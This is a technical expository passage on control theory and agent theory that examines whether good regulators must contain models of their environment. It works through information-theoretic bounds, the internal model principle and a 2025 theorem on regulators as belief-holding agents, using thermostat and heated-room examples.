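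Mutual information is also only a rough substitute for a model, because it measures how closely the actions follow the state, whether or not they do so usefully. For example, the reversed thermostat's heater setting carries as much information about the temperature as the original's.

### Reaching a goal instead of reducing entropy

The entropy bound can also miss information that an agent needs to achieve something difficult. Suppose each night is equally likely to be cold or hot, and the plants in a greenhouse survive only if the gardener heats it on cold nights and ventilates it on hot ones. A gardener who always does the right thing removes one bit of entropy, because the weather is uncertain but the plants are certain to survive. A gardener who never does anything also removes one bit, because the plants are certain to die. B is therefore 1 bit, and the bound doesn't imply that the successful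 gardener knows anything about the weather.

A 2026 extension replaces entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes and a goal. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If the goal is for a single outcome to always occur, the divergence is −log₂ of the probability of that outcome. The extension calculates the divergence for each state of the environment and takes the average.

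A gardener who doesn't know the weather does best on this measure by tossing a coin. The plants then survive with probability 1/2 in either kind of weather, and the average divergence is 1 bit. Always heating would make the divergence infinite, because the plants would never survive a hot night. If an agent reaches the goal perfectly, the mutual information between its actions and the environment is at least the smallest divergence achievable by an agent that can't observe the environment. The successful gardener's actions must therefore carry at least one bit of information about the weather. For agents that sometimes fail, the bound includes a correction that shrinks to zero as the failures disappear.

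This version suits good sets better than the original, because staying in G can itself be the goal. Suppose the toy room is equally likely to be at 19 or 22 degrees. To keep it in range for one more step, an agent must heat at 19 and cool at 22, so its actions must carry one bit of information about the temperature. If the room is equally likely to be at 20 or 21, either action keeps it in range for one more step, so the agent needs no information about the temperature for that step. How much an agent must know therefore depends on where the system might be, which the 2025 definition of a good regulator does not specify.

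### Regulation as compression

Entropy and mutual information are defined only for probability distributions, so they don't apply to a single run of a system. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces them with measures that do. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

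Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Let a be the complexity of the world's output when the regulator is working, and b its complexity when the regulator's signal is always zero. Ruffini calls the regulator good if Δ = b − a is positive, meaning that it makes the output easier to compress.

The information that the two programs share is

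M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

where K(W, R) is the length of the shortest joint description. If M is positive, knowing the regulator makes the world easier to describe, and Ruffini then counts the regulator as containing a model of the world. In the published version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), he explains that this shared structure could include a time constant, a set point or a class of disturbances. The regulator need not contain a working copy of anything in the world, which is what the internal model principle in control theory requires.

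The main theorem concerns an observer who sees the output x and considers which world and regulator produced it. Before seeing x, the observer gives each program a probability of 2 to the power of minus its length, so that shorter programs are more probable. The theorem states that the posterior probability of any particular pair is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the pair. The reasoning has three steps:

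1. Given x, the probability of a pair is roughly 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)), and K(x) is a.
2. By the definition of M, K(W, R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M.
3. The world can produce its unregulated output without any help from the regulator, so K(W) is at least b, apart from a constant. The exponent is therefore at most M − (b − a), again apart from a constant.

For example, if the gap is 100 bits, a pair that shares only 20 bits has a posterior probability of at most C × 2⁻⁸⁰. Ruffini concludes that low shared information becomes exponentially unlikely as the gap grows, and that the probability that M is at least k bits below Δ is on the order of 2⁻ᵏ.

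A large gap doesn't by itself show that a regulator contains much information about the world, because the theorem's bound applies to each pair separately and there may be a vast number of pairs. For example, a radio might play 1,000 bits of random static while a regulator only holds down the mute button. The output is silence, so Δ is about 1,000. The regulator is a tiny program, and M can't be much larger than the regulator's length, so M is tiny too. For any particular piece of static, the posterior probability of this explanation is only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible pieces of static, and together they make the explanation quite probable.

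No algorithm can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so Ruffini suggests estimating a and b with a compression program such as gzip. The length of a compressed file is an upper bound on the complexity, up to a constant, but the difference between two upper bounds may be larger or smaller than the true gap.

An agent can keep a system in a good set without making its output any simpler. Ruffini counts an ordinary on/off thermostat as a good regulator because the temperature settles into a regular pattern. In the toy room, the temperature stays in range only with the thermostat, but it also follows a very simple pattern when the heater is always off, falling by one degree at every step, so the gap in complexity is close to zero. Irregular draughts don't change this. With or without the thermostat, someone who knew the starting state could work out from the temperatures exactly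 when each draught came, so both records are about as complex as the draughts.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

A regulator's choices can reveal the probabilities they depend on if it faces enough different decisions. In the window example, a night with a threshold between 60 and 69 per cent would distinguish the two sensors, because the regulator would send someone when one sensor signalled but not when the other did. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a similar idea to recover a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour. They wanted to know whether an AI system could become generally capable without learning such a model.

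Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see the current one. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

The agent receives a goal and then acts. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent.

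Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with probability 0.7, and we want to find this number by watching the robot. We ask it to push the door ten times, returning to the same place after each attempt, and to commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better option, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 per cent chance. An optimal robot therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" as r goes from 6 to 7, and we can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range. If the robot sometimes chooses the worse option, the switching point is less clear, but the estimate will still be close if the robot's failure rate is low.

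Richens and colleagues prove that their procedure can recover every transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table gives this limit for a transition with a probability of one half.

| Depth of goals n | Limit on the error if δ = 0 | Limit on the error if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have a policy that contains an accurate model, even if it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. For rare transitions, the error may still be large compared with P, so the agent can be ignorant of unlikely events. The proof requires competence only at a particular set of n goals like those in the door example, not at every goal of depth n.

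The theorem does not apply to agents that plan only one step ahead. If every goal must be achieved immediately after the first action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. It can choose a door that opens 70 per cent of the time over one that opens 60 per cent of the time without knowing either number. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing definite about any transition probability.

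They also tested the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

This result uses the most demanding sense of "model" so far, because the recovered probabilities predict what the environment will do next. A constant policy, which counted as a model in 1970, would fail most of the goals. But Richens and colleagues show only that someone who knows the agent's policy can work out the probabilities. They say this doesn't prove the agent uses a model to plan.

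A policy for a single goal contains much less information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions, and assume that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. They prove that an optimal deterministic policy for any one non-constant reward provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. There are mⁿ deterministic policies, and each is equally likely to be optimal because no action is special in advance. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits, whereas a full model of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

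Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent can see the whole state. If it can't, its chance of success depends on a mixture of the hidden states the environment might be in. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that environments with different hidden workings can then lead to identical behaviour, so the original argument fails. It offers a repair in which the model consists of predictions about future observations instead of probabilities for hidden states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, and shows that competence at goals with just two alternatives is enough.

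An agent that merely stays in a good set doesn't meet the assumptions of any of these theorems about world models. The goals that Richens and colleagues use require an agent to reach certain states now, next or eventually, whereas a good regulator must always remain among certain states. The thermostat also has only one goal, so nobody can give it a choice between two tasks and find the point at which its choice switches. A good regulator need not be optimal for any reward either, since it can be clumsy or wasteful as long as the system never leaves G.

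## The internal model principle

The internal model principle of control theory is closer to the 2025 definition than the theorems about pursuing goals are, because it also concerns a system that must stay on target indefinitely. The principle is roughly that a controller that keeps a system on target despite outside signals must contain a copy of whatever generates those signals. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003), Sontag traces the idea to biological cybernetics and describes it as a template for many possible theorems, each with its own assumptions and meaning of "copy".

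### Cancelling a constant disturbance

Engineers used one case of the principle long before anyone proved a general version. According to *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), they knew by the 1930s that a controller that responds only to the current error can make it small only by responding very strongly. If the target is constant, the controller can remove the error completely with an integrator, which adds up past errors.

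A room with an adjustable heater shows why. Let eₙ be the error at step n, meaning the number of degrees by which the room is too warm. In each step the room loses d degrees through an open window and the heater adds uₙ degrees, so

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ + uₙ − d.

A negative uₙ means cooling. If the controller responds only to the current error, with uₙ = −eₙ, the next error is always −d and the room stays d degrees too cold. Now suppose that the controller also has a memory m, and follows the rules

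uₙ = mₙ − 2eₙ,  mₙ₊₁ = mₙ − eₙ.

The memory is the sum of past errors with the sign reversed. In the table, the room loses 3 degrees per step until someone opens the window wider.

| Step | Heat loss d | Error e | Memory m | Heating u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two steps after each change the error is zero again, and the memory equals the new heat loss. Combining the rules gives eₙ₊₂ = dₙ − dₙ₊₁, so after the first two steps the error depends only on changes in the heat loss. Sontag shows that every linear system that adapts fully to constant signals responds only to changes in them, and that such a system always contains an integrator driven by the error. (In a linear system, effects add together and grow in proportion to their causes.)

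Any controller whose only input is the error needs something like this memory. While the error is zero, the controller receives the same input whether the room is losing 3 degrees per step or 5, but it has to supply 3 degrees of heating in one case and 5 in the other. Its internal state must therefore differ between the two cases, and must keep the heating constant while the error remains zero, just as the heat loss stays constant by itself.

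A disturbance with a different pattern requires a different memory. Suppose the room loses one degree in one step, gains one in the next, and so on. The integrating controller now has an error of 2 degrees at every step, which is worse than the 1 degree it would have with no memory. A better controller sets uₙ = mₙ and mₙ₊₁ = −mₙ − eₙ, which brings the error to zero within two steps. Once the error is zero, the memory changes sign at every step, as the disturbance does.

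The memory need not be a separate component. Sontag's example is a model of how the bacterium *E. coli* responds to chemicals around it. The activity of its receptors returns to a standard level after the concentration of a chemical changes to a new constant value. In the model's equations, the total concentration of receptors rises at a rate proportional to how far their activity is below that level, and falls when the activity is above it. The total concentration of receptors is therefore the integrator.

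### Francis and Wonham's theorem

In 1976 Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published the best-known theorem of this kind. It applies to linear systems divided into a controller and a plant, which is the thing the controller regulates. They required the controller to be robust, meaning it must still bring the error to zero if the plant changes slightly. They proved that such a controller must respond to the error and contain a model of the outside signals.

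Some such condition is necessary because, as Sontag points out, a system whose output is zero whatever its input adapts perfectly without containing a copy of anything. A less extreme case is a controller that has no memory, measures the heat loss directly and sets uₙ = d − eₙ. It removes any error in one step. Once the error is zero, its action equals the heat loss, so it counts as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. But if the heater ages and supplies only 90 per cent of uₙ, then with a heat loss of 3 degrees per step the room settles a third of a degree too cold. The integrating controller still brings the error towards zero, because the value in its memory keeps growing until the weaker heater supplies enough heat.

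Conant and Ashby called error control inferior because it could never remove all the variation in the outcome. The integrating controller does remove all of this variation when the disturbance is constant, although the error is its only input. Once the value stored in its memory equals the heat loss, it needs no more information until the heat loss changes.

Robustness can be hard to check in living things, because it requires showing that the organism still adapts after a wide range of changes to its chemistry. Sontag therefore proved a version of the principle that replaces robustness with a condition called signal detection, under which the output must react to sudden changes in the input. This condition suits bacteria, which need to notice a change before they adapt to it, but it fits a car's suspension less well, since a suspension ideally would not react to a bump at all.

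### The abstract version

*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) proves a version of the principle for abstract automata, which have only states and a rule that gives the next state. Wonham and J. S. A. Hepburn later extended the approach to smooth nonlinear systems. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the abstract principle in terms of sets and functions. The same four researchers also published the 2025 definition of a good regulator.

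Their system has three parts. The plant is the thing to be regulated, such as a room, and the controller acts on it. The source of outside signals is usually called the exosystem in control theory. Baltieri and colleagues call it the environment, but for Virgo and colleagues the environment also includes the plant. Four assumptions lead to the principle:

- Separation: the exosystem changes by its own rule, and nothing influences it. The plant responds to the exosystem and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
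- Attraction: there is a forward-closed set of on-target states that the full system eventually enters from every starting state.
- Autonomy: within this attracting set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, and not on its input from the plant.
- Matching: each state of the exosystem that occurs in the attracting set occurs there in exactly one state of the full system.

An attracting set of this kind is therefore a regulating set that the system reaches wherever it starts. Autonomy comes from error feedback. If a controller's only input is the error, it receives no input while the error is zero, so it has to continue by its own rule.

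The first theorem needs only separation, attraction and autonomy. Let h be the update map of the full system, let f(s) be the controller's state when the full system is in state s, and let g be the rule that the controller follows in the attracting set. The controller's state after one step is f(h(s)), and by autonomy it is also g(f(s)). So

f(h(s)) = g(f(s))

for every s in the attracting set, which is the condition for f to be a homomorphism. In this sense the controller models the full system, including the plant and itself. The model may merge many states of the full system into one state of the controller.

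The matching assumption gives Hepburn and Wonham's conclusion that the controller models the exosystem. Each exosystem state w that occurs in the attracting set belongs to a single full state s(w), and therefore to a single controller state f(s(w)). When the exosystem moves from w to its next state w′, the full system moves from s(w) to s(w′), and g takes the controller from f(s(w)) to f(s(w′)). The map from exosystem states to controller states is therefore a homomorphism too.

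In the heated room with a constant heat loss, the attracting set pairs each loss with an error of 0 and a memory equal to that loss. For example, it pairs a loss of 3 with a memory of 3. All four assumptions hold, and the memory stays constant, like the heat loss.

Wonham adds a condition, detectability, that makes the copy complete. The exosystem is detectable if its present state can be worked out from the controller's present and future states alone. Suppose two different states of the attracting set had the same controller state. By autonomy, the controller would then go through the same states forever in both cases, so watching it could not distinguish them. Detectability rules this out, so different exosystem states must have different controller states.

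Baltieri and colleagues point out that their model is a map between two systems that belongs to a designer's or theorist's description of them. The word "internal" can therefore mislead, because the model need not correspond to a distinct mechanism inside the controller.

### The thermostat and the 2025 definition

The toy thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, which keeps the room between 19 and 22 degrees. Nothing outside disturbs the room, so the exosystem has a single state that never changes. The thermostat reads the new temperature after each step, but the new temperature depends only on the old one and the heater setting, so the example fits the framework.

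Every starting state leads to the two-state cycle {(on, 20), (off, 21)}, because a cold room warms and a hot room cools until it reaches the cycle. On the cycle, "on" is always followed by "off" and "off" by "on". The controller's current setting therefore determines its next one, so the theorem about the full system applies. In this model, "on" stands for 20 degrees and "off" for 21. The matching assumption fails because the exosystem's only state occurs in both states of the cycle. The thermostat therefore models the room and itself, but has no changing disturbance to model.

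Whether the theorem applies depends on which attracting set the observer chooses. The thermostat's largest regulating set has six states and also attracts every starting state, since it contains the cycle. But in this set, the current heater setting doesn't determine the next one. From (on, 19) the room warms to 20 and the heater stays on, while from (on, 20) the room warms to 21 and the heater switches off. The autonomy assumption therefore fails for this set, so the theorem doesn't apply.

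A regular draught can make the assumption fail whichever set the observer chooses. Suppose that a draught takes one extra degree from the room in every other step. From every starting state, the system then settles into a cycle of four states:

| Heater and temperature now | Draught in this step | Heater and temperature next |
|---|---|---|
| (on, 20) | yes | (on, 20) |
| (on, 20) | no | (off, 21) |
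| (off, 21) | yes | (on, 19) |
| (on, 19) | no | (on, 20) |

The thermostat is a good regulator because it keeps the room between 19 and 21 degrees forever. But "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off", depending on the sensor. Every attracting set must contain this on-off cycle, so none satisfies the autonomy assumption. The draught follows the simplest possible pattern, yet the thermostat keeps the room in range without reproducing it.

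The 2025 definition requires only that a regulating set exist. The set need not attract other states. Within the set, the agent can keep using its sensor, and one state of the outside world can occur with many states of the agent. The definition also doesn't set apart a source of disturbances that the agent cannot influence.

The theorem also removes two other restrictions. Baltieri and colleagues define a controller's target by the states of the exosystem and the plant, whereas a good set can also include conditions on the agent itself. Their controller also receives the plant's complete state as input, which Virgo and colleagues regard as a serious limit for agents with bodies, whose senses reveal only part of their surroundings.

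### Objections to the assumptions

Baltieri and colleagues call autonomy a strong assumption that many control strategies violate. If there is noise and the target includes a margin for error, the controller has to keep reacting to the noise to stay within the margin. Even without noise, the error may shrink at every step but never reach zero, so the controller keeps receiving a signal, as in the heated room with the weakened heater. An engineer could treat very small errors as zero, but in some systems small errors grow, so ignoring them can give the wrong prediction.

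Baltieri and colleagues find the matching assumption even harder to motivate. It requires the exosystem's state to determine the states of both the plant and the controller. This fails in the draughty room, where the exosystem has two states, "draught" and "no draught", and each occurs in two of the four states of the cycle. They regard the theorem about the full system as the stronger result because the theorem about the exosystem follows from it only with this extra assumption.

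Another objection is that the conditions don't require the controller to control anything. For example, the controller and the exosystem could be two accurate clocks with no connection between them, with a state counted as good if the clocks show the same time. If they agree now they will always agree, and each clock's next reading depends only on its present one. This satisfies Wonham's 1976 conditions, which required the set of good states to be forward-closed but not to attract other states. Each clock then counts as a perfect model of the other, yet moving the hands of one doesn't change the other. Thobani makes a related complaint, that the principle's definition of a model is far too permissive.

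The attraction assumption excludes this example, because clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart. But an observer can satisfy the assumption by counting every combination of readings as good. Separation, attraction and autonomy then hold, and each clock models the pair. Baltieri and colleagues call such a model trivial, because the clocks are not coupled and the reading of one gives no information about the other.

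The principle would need several changes before it could support the claim that capable agents contain models of the world. It covers only the states in which the controller is already succeeding, but a system that steers the world from bad states to good ones would presumably need a model of the bad states too. It also doesn't allow for random events. An autonomous, deterministic controller can match a clock, but it would soon lose track of a series of coin tosses. To follow random events, an agent's model has to change when the world does, which requires a causal connection between the two, not just matching patterns. Finally, the principle would have to require that the agent's actions make a difference, which the clocks' actions do not.

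### Is the principle a theorem or a definition?

A 2026 restatement reduces the abstract principle to two assumptions, that the system stays within a set of good states and that no two states in that set have the same controller state. As argued above, autonomy and detectability together imply the second.

With these assumptions the conclusion follows almost at once. Each controller state belongs to exactly one full state, and applying the update map to that full state gives the controller's next state. The resulting rule for the controller copies the full system exactly, because the controller's states are in effect new names for the full system's states, and renaming states doesn't change how a system behaves. The argument doesn't use the fact that the states are good, so the restatement suggests reading the principle as close to a definition of "internal model" rather than a discovery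 about regulators.

The same work proposes a replacement based on how much an observer could infer about the system from the controller's behaviour. In each state of the full system, the controller has a plan, which becomes its state at the next step. An observer who knows the plan can rule out every next state of the full system in which the controller's state differs from the plan. The internal model lists the next states that remain possible from each present state. It is exact if only one remains possible from each.

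The toy thermostat has a partial model by this standard. Suppose an observer knows nothing about how the room behaves except that the system never leaves the six-state regulating set. Each of the six states could have any of six successors, which allows 6⁶ = 46,656 update maps. The thermostat's next setting is "on" in three of the possible successors and "off" in the other three, so knowing the next setting from each state leaves three possible successors per state, or 3⁶ = 729 update maps. If the observer knows that the system stays on the two-state cycle, only one possibility remains and the model is exact.

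Unlike the older principle, the proposal measures degrees of modelling. It also covers controllers that depend on their sensors, because a plan can depend on the whole state of the system. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of the clocks. One clock's next reading doesn't rule out any reading of the other, unless the observer already knows that the two agree, in which case the model is exact again. The proposal also doesn't require the controller to achieve anything, so it provides a way to measure models but no reason why a good regulator should have one.

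### How far the linear theorem answers the objections

Defenders can reply that some of these objections apply to the abstract version but not to the linear theorem. In stable linear systems, for example, the matching assumption follows from stability. Suppose two copies of the heated room have the same heat loss but start at different temperatures and with different memories. The difference between them changes exactly as a single room with no heat loss would, so it shrinks to zero. Both copies end in the same state, so each heat loss has exactly one final state. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to an attentive but passive audience.

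Wonham also sketches an argument that derives autonomy from robustness instead of assuming it. If the exosystem and plant can vary over a wide range while the controller's course stays the same, the controller's next state must be the same in all these cases, so it can't depend on the exosystem or the plant. This depends on what Wonham calls a crucial assumption about how widely the exosystem and plant can vary. The argument doesn't cover the toy thermostat in a draughty room, because different patterns of draughts lead to different sequences of heater settings.

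*About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) states that an internal model is both necessary and sufficient for robust regulation of linear systems. So however we use the word "model", an engineer who knows what kind of signal to expect knows what to build into the controller, such as an integrator for a constant signal or an oscillator of the right frequency for a sine wave.

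The reply is much weaker for nonlinear systems. Bin and colleagues consider a plant disturbed by a wave of known frequency. If the disturbance is proportional to the wave, a controller with a matching oscillator can cancel it. But they prove that if the disturbance can be any slightly distorted version of the wave, no smooth controller with finitely many variables can guarantee an error of zero. Intuitively, a distorted wave can contain infinitely many component waves of different frequencies, and the controller would need an oscillator for each. Bin and colleagues conclude that designers who want robustness in such systems should aim for approximate regulation, in which the error only has to stay within some limit in the long run, as in the thermostat's task.

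An internal model also does not ensure that a system stays within good states on the way to its target. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) notes that the principle guarantees that the error converges, but guarantees little about how the error and the control input behave before then. In the heated room, the integrating controller let the temperature fall 3 degrees below its target before the memory had adjusted. If the observer accepts a deviation of at most 2 degrees, the system leaves the good set at the first step from that starting state, even though its controller has the model that the principle requires.

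## The 2025 theorem that every good regulator can be read as having beliefs

In its abstract form, the internal model principle requires a controller to follow its own rule once the system is on target, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat that keeps reacting to draughts. In 2025 Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that drops this requirement and covers every agent with a regulating set. It shows that an observer can pair each of the agent's states with a belief about the environment. As the agent acts and senses, these beliefs change as a careful person's would, and they always imply that the agent is achieving its goal.

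For Conant and Ashby, as in the internal model principle, a model is a map from the system to the regulator. Virgo and colleagues instead use a map from the agent's states to sets of environment states. Using Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris's distinction between being a model and having one, they say their agents have models. But they add that such a model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

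### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

A belief here is the set of environment states that the agent considers possible. For example, {19, 20, 21} is the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. A set with one member represents certainty, and the set of all environment states represents complete uncertainty. The theory is possibilistic, meaning that each state is either possible or impossible and has no probability attached.

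The beliefs are about a model environment, which has a set Z of states and an evolution function f. Given a state and an action, f returns the next state and a sensor value. The model can be the same as the real environment, but it doesn't have to be.

Suppose that a person knows the environment is in one of the states in B. The person takes the action a and then receives the sensor value s. To work out which states are now possible, the person can apply f to each state z in B together with the action a. This gives a list of next states, each with the sensor value that would accompany it. The person then crosses out every next state whose sensor value is not s. The remaining states are

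update(B, a, s) = {z′ : f(z, a) = (z′, s) for some z in B}.

For example, suppose a room is at 20 degrees and nobody knows whether its window is open. In one step, the heater warms the room by one degree if the window is shut, but only holds the temperature steady if it is open. The sensor shows only the temperature. The starting belief is {(20, open), (20, shut)}. After one step with the heater on, the state is either (20, open) with a reading of 20 or (21, shut) with a reading of 21. If the sensor shows 21, only (21, shut) remains, so the person knows that the window is shut even though the sensor can't detect windows.

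The person may then forget some of this. Virgo and colleagues allow any new belief that contains update(B, a, s), so the person could adopt {(21, open), (21, shut)} and forget whether the window is open. Forgetting never turns a true belief into a false one, because the larger set still includes the true state. Forgetting may also be sensible if the lost information doesn't matter for the task. Some agents have to forget. For example, a thermostat with two states can have at most two different beliefs, however many temperatures its sensor can show.

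### When a set of beliefs is consistent

A belief map ψ assigns a set of environment states ψ(x) to each agent state x. In state x the agent takes the action r(x), receives a sensor value s and moves to the state u(x, s). A person who started with the belief ψ(x) would now have update(ψ(x), r(x), s), or a larger set after forgetting. Virgo and colleagues therefore call ψ consistent if

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

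for every x and every s. The new belief can be vaguer than the evidence allows, but it can't exclude anything that the evidence leaves possible.

An observer can't attribute just any beliefs under this rule. Suppose an observer says the toy thermostat believes the room is at 20 degrees when the heater is on and at 22 when it is off. If the heater is on at 20, the room warms to 21 and the thermostat switches the heater off. The only temperature still possible is 21, but the suggested belief for "off" excludes it, so the suggestion is inconsistent. A map that gives every agent state the belief "anything is possible" is always consistent.

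A belief can rule out some sensor values. In the room with the window, no state in the starting belief leads to a reading of 25, so the update for that reading is the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the consistency condition allows any belief afterwards. The same thing happens in an earlier probabilistic theory that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor presented in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). They compared it to the rule in logic that any proposition follows from a contradiction, and suggested stricter alternatives, such as leaving the agent without any belief after an impossible input.

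A belief can be empty, meaning that no state of the environment would make it true. Virgo and colleagues call such beliefs absurd and compare them to believing that 0 = 1. An agent never comes to hold an empty belief if it starts with a non-empty one and receives only sensor values that its beliefs allow. At least one environment state then remains possible after each update, and by consistency it belongs to the next belief, so that belief isn't empty either.

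### Goals and the subjective good regulator

The observer adds a normative map φ to describe what the agent is trying to do. For each agent state x, the set φ(x) contains the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal while it is in x. For the toy thermostat, φ(on) and φ(off) both contain the temperatures from 19 to 22. The landlord who objects to heating a room at 22 degrees would remove 22 from φ(on) only. If an animal is dead in state x, φ(x) is empty, because no environment would make that state acceptable. The normative map doesn't have to satisfy any consistency condition.

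The agent is a subjective good regulator, relative to a model, a consistent belief map ψ and a normative map φ, if:

- ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every agent state x;
- ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x.

The subset condition means that whatever state the agent is in, its belief implies that it is achieving its goal. Because the beliefs are consistent, this is still true after each action and any sensor value the beliefs allow. The observer can therefore say that the agent always acts so that, as far as it knows, it will still be succeeding at the next step. Requiring a non-empty belief prevents the observer from making every agent qualify by attributing an empty belief to every state.

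### The lemma and the theorem

The theorem takes the model to be the environment itself, with states Y and evolution function e. Let R be any set of combined states (x, y), and define

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

This means that ψ(x) lists the environment states that occur together with x in R. The lemma states that R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is a consistent belief map. The proof rewrites one condition as the other:

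1. R is forward-closed if, for every (x, y) in R, the next combined state (u(x, s), y′) is also in R, where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
2. By the definition of ψ, this is the same as saying that for every x and every y in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)).
3. Now fix x and a sensor value s, and collect all the next states y′ that come from some y in ψ(x) together with that value of s. These states form the set update(ψ(x), r(x), s). Step 2 therefore says that this set is a subset of ψ(u(x, s)) for every x and s, which is the consistency condition.

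Each step also works in reverse, so the two conditions are equivalent.

Let G be the good set and define φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}. The theorem states that R is a regulating set for G exactly when the agent is a subjective good regulator with this model, ψ and φ. The three conditions on R match three conditions on the beliefs.

| Condition on R | Condition on the beliefs | Why they are equivalent |
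|---|---|---|
| R is forward-closed | ψ is consistent | the lemma |
| R is non-empty | ψ(x) is non-empty for some x | (x, y) is in R exactly when y is in ψ(x) |
| R ⊆ G | ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x | each says that if (x, y) is in R, it is also in G |

Every good regulator has at least one regulating set, so an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and imply success. The proof doesn't require the agent to be optimal or simple, to see the whole environment, or to stop responding to its sensor.

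The proof is short because, as Virgo and colleagues put it, ψ and φ are R and G in disguise. Anyone who knows R can write down ψ without looking inside the agent, and will learn nothing new about how it works, so this renaming may not explain how the agent regulates anything. But the equivalence between the consistency condition and forward-closure is still a real result, because the consistency condition comes from asking how a person should reason about an uncertain environment, which has nothing to do with regulation. Conversely, a designer who starts with an accurate model and gives an agent consistent beliefs that always imply success can be sure that the agent is a good regulator.

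### What the thermostat believes

The toy thermostat's largest regulating set contains (on, 19), (on, 20), (on, 21), (off, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 22). With this set, ψ(on) is {19, 20, 21} and ψ(off) is {20, 21, 22}. Both contain only good temperatures, which are 19 to 22. From each setting, the thermostat can keep or change its setting, which gives four kinds of update.

| Setting now | Belief now | Reading | Temperature still possible | New setting | New belief |
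|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19, 20, 21 | 20 | 20 | on | 19, 20, 21 |
| on | 19, 20, 21 | 21 or 22 | only the one shown | off | 20, 21, 22 |
| off | 20, 21, 22 | 19 or 20 | only the one shown | on | 19, 20, 21 |
| off | 20, 21, 22 | 21 | 21 | off | 20, 21, 22 |

In every row the new belief includes the temperature that is still possible, so the belief map is consistent. Every row also involves forgetting. For example, a reading of 21 proves that the room is at 21 degrees, but the thermostat's next state is "off", which stands for any temperature from 20 to 22.

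If the observer chooses the two-state cycle {(on, 20), (off, 21)} instead, ψ(on) is {20} and ψ(off) is {21}. When the heater is on, the only possible reading is 21, which leads to "off" and the belief {21}. When it is off, the only possible reading is 20, which leads back to "on" and {20}. The thermostat forgets nothing and is always certain of the temperature. This certainty comes from the observer's assumption that the system is on the cycle, not from the sensor, since the observer already knows what each reading will be.

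The same device therefore has vague or certain beliefs depending on the observer's choice of R. An installer who doesn't know how the room will start has reason to use the largest set, while someone studying a thermostat that has been running for an hour could use the cycle. This thermostat has nine regulating sets, and each gives a different belief map. One, with four states, gives the beliefs "19 or 20" for on and "21 or 22" for off, which is probably closest to how an engineer would describe the device.

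Without forgetting, only the cycle, of the nine, would give a consistent belief map. The sensor shows the exact temperature, so each new belief would have to contain exactly one temperature, but the thermostat has only two states to store it in.

### An agent that regulates itself

When the good set describes the agent's own condition, the beliefs are still about the environment. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that every system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment.

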